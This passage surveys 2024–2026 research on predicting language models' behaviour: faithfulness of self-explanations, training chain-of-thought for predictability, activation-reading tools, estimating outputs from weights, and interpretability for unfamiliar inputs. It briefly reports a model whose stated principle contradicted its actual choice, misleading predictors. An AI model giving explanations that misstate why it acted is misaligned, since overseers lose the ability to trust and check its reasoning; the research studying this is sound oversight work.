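*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence that language models' explanations help predict their outputs. The researchers asked 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Five other models then predicted each model's judgement on another case from the same dataset that differed in at most two details, such as the patient's age. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement.

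Much of this benefit did not depend on the model's knowledge of itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the replacements provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. A reasonable argument for an answer evidently helps to predict related answers, whichever model writes it. The remaining tenth is consistent across all five families of models, and the researchers take it as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that other models lack.

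Explanations can also mislead. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of them led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, again killing the men, although its stated principle implied that it would drive on.

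Run-to-run variation limits these experiments, because nobody can reliably predict a model that answers the same question differently each time. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model's explanations also vary between runs, so a single run is weak evidence about whether they are faithful. Mayne and colleagues estimated the limit for two models by asking the same questions repeatedly. Even someone who always knew the most likely answer could have achieved only 78% of the possible improvement for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The explanations produced about 35% for both, so most of the shortfall had other causes.

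Developers can train models to write reasoning that makes their answers easier to predict, but the benefit may be narrow. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded models when another model could predict their answers from their written reasoning. Training raised the predictors' score by 35 points when they had to say whether an answer would change without a hint planted in the question, but by only 2 points on ordinary related questions. The gain also didn't carry over to hints that argued against an option. Success on planted hints is therefore weak evidence that a model's reasoning will help people predict its answers to other questions.

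### Whether looking inside helps

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a predictor with access to a model's activations does better than one that sees only text, using odd behaviour found in ordinary conversations. For example, Gemma 3 27B made a mistake about a short program that adds min to a whole number from 0 to max − 1. With max = 10 and min = 2, the result can be anything from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The variable names caused the mistake, which fell from 26 of 30 answers to 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed max and min to a and b.

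The researchers collected 1,294 claims of this kind, each saying that a particular edit to a prompt would change how often Gemma did something. They had run every edit, so they knew which claims were true. Three leading language models then estimated the probability of each claim from the text of the conversation, with or without a tool for reading Gemma's activations. One tool was a sparse autoencoder and another was a natural language autoencoder. The third, an activation oracle, is a model trained to answer questions about activations. These are the AUC scores, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

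| Tool | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. Letting Opus use the tools more often made no difference, and the tools didn't help with a second model, Qwen3-8B, either.

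The tools revealed relevant concepts, but rarely showed how one led to another. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions stated the connection for only three of the 479 claims in which the edit changed Gemma's behaviour. In one case, Gemma filled in the name of a video streamer, "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions of its activations mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Without those descriptions, the predictor had correctly identified where the name came from.

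This is a serious negative result for tools that read activations, but it doesn't cover all interpretability methods. Karvonen and colleagues didn't allow activation patching, because changing a model's activations comes close to running the experiment the predictor is supposed to forecast. They suggest that predicting the effect of an edit may require access to weights or circuits. Tools that read activations have also helped researchers find behaviour that others had deliberately trained into a model. Such narrow training often leaves concepts in the activations that are unrelated to the prompt and therefore easy to spot.

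Training worked better than reading activations. After Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on tens of thousands of such claims about their own behaviour, the models judged new claims about as well as Opus 4.8 did from reading the conversation. But a Llama model trained on the same claims about Qwen3-8B predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour just as well as Qwen3-8B did. The training seems to have taught general facts about how Qwen behaves, which any model could learn, rather than how to examine its own workings. Mayne and colleagues, however, found a small advantage for self-explanations, and researchers haven't yet explained the difference.

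### Estimating behaviour from the weights

Some researchers want to calculate a network's behaviour directly from its weights, mainly because testing usually misses rare failures. If one answer in ten million is dangerous, a million random tests have about a 90% chance of finding none.

Such a calculation can replace testing for a single neuron, for example. Suppose the neuron computes 3x₁ + 4x₂ and replaces negative totals with zero. Its two inputs are independent random numbers that follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The total then follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the neuron's average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Estimating this by averaging the outputs for 100 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.3, and reducing that error to 0.03 would take 10,000 inputs.

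In later layers, the activations depend on one another and no longer follow bell curves. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, account for this with cumulants, numbers that summarise a distribution. The first cumulants are the averages, the second measure how much the activations vary and how they vary together, and higher ones measure departures from a bell curve. The method, developed at the Alignment Research Center, an American nonprofit, computes each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, through to the output, without running any inputs through the network. Using more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

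Random testing takes time proportional to n²/ε² to achieve a squared error of ε², where n is the number of neurons per layer. Wu and colleagues proved that their fastest method takes time proportional to n/ε². The proof applies to networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and certain kinds of neurons, when the required error is small enough. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method outperformed random testing over a wide range of amounts of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was greater for rarer outcomes.

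These networks had not been trained, however. Training creates structure in the weights that the method doesn't yet take into account, and estimates are harder to make for networks with more layers. The method also needs a mathematical description of the possible inputs, which is feasible for board games or simulations, but nobody has one for what customers might type into a chatbot. And it estimates averages and how often rare outcomes occur, not the answer to a particular question.

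*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) sets out a more ambitious goal for this kind of research, which is to estimate a slow network's output on one unfamiliar input without running the network. The estimate would rely on a faster network trained for the same task and on an understanding of how both networks work.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Knowing which parts of a model produced its past answers has helped researchers predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, but only in small models or on narrow tasks. Circuits helped them predict mistakes in GPT-2's choice of names and in a sparse model's handling of nested lists, but only after long study of a single simple task in each case.

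*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) forecasts a model's failures more systematically. The researchers identified the internal features that a language model used to solve a task on familiar inputs, then checked whether it used the same mechanism on unfamiliar ones. Across five tasks, features that affected the answer better predicted whether it would be right than features that were only correlated with it. This is good evidence that attribution can help, although the model has to process each new input before anyone can check its mechanism. The bank can therefore use the method to identify an answer that is likely to be wrong before a customer sees it, but not to list in advance all the questions that its chatbot will get wrong.

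No one has had comparable success predicting the general behaviour of large models. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting failures on unfamiliar inputs as a significant challenge for current interpretability. Barez and colleagues say developers still don't fully understand how their systems will behave in unfamiliar situations.

Researchers can sometimes predict a model's output without finding the part that produced it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained hundreds of small transformers on artificial tasks that more than one rule could solve. The rules gave the same answers on familiar inputs but different answers on new ones. The researchers could use each model's attention patterns on familiar inputs to predict which rule it would follow on new ones. But when they ablated those patterns,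 they found that some had been suppressing the rule they were used to predict.
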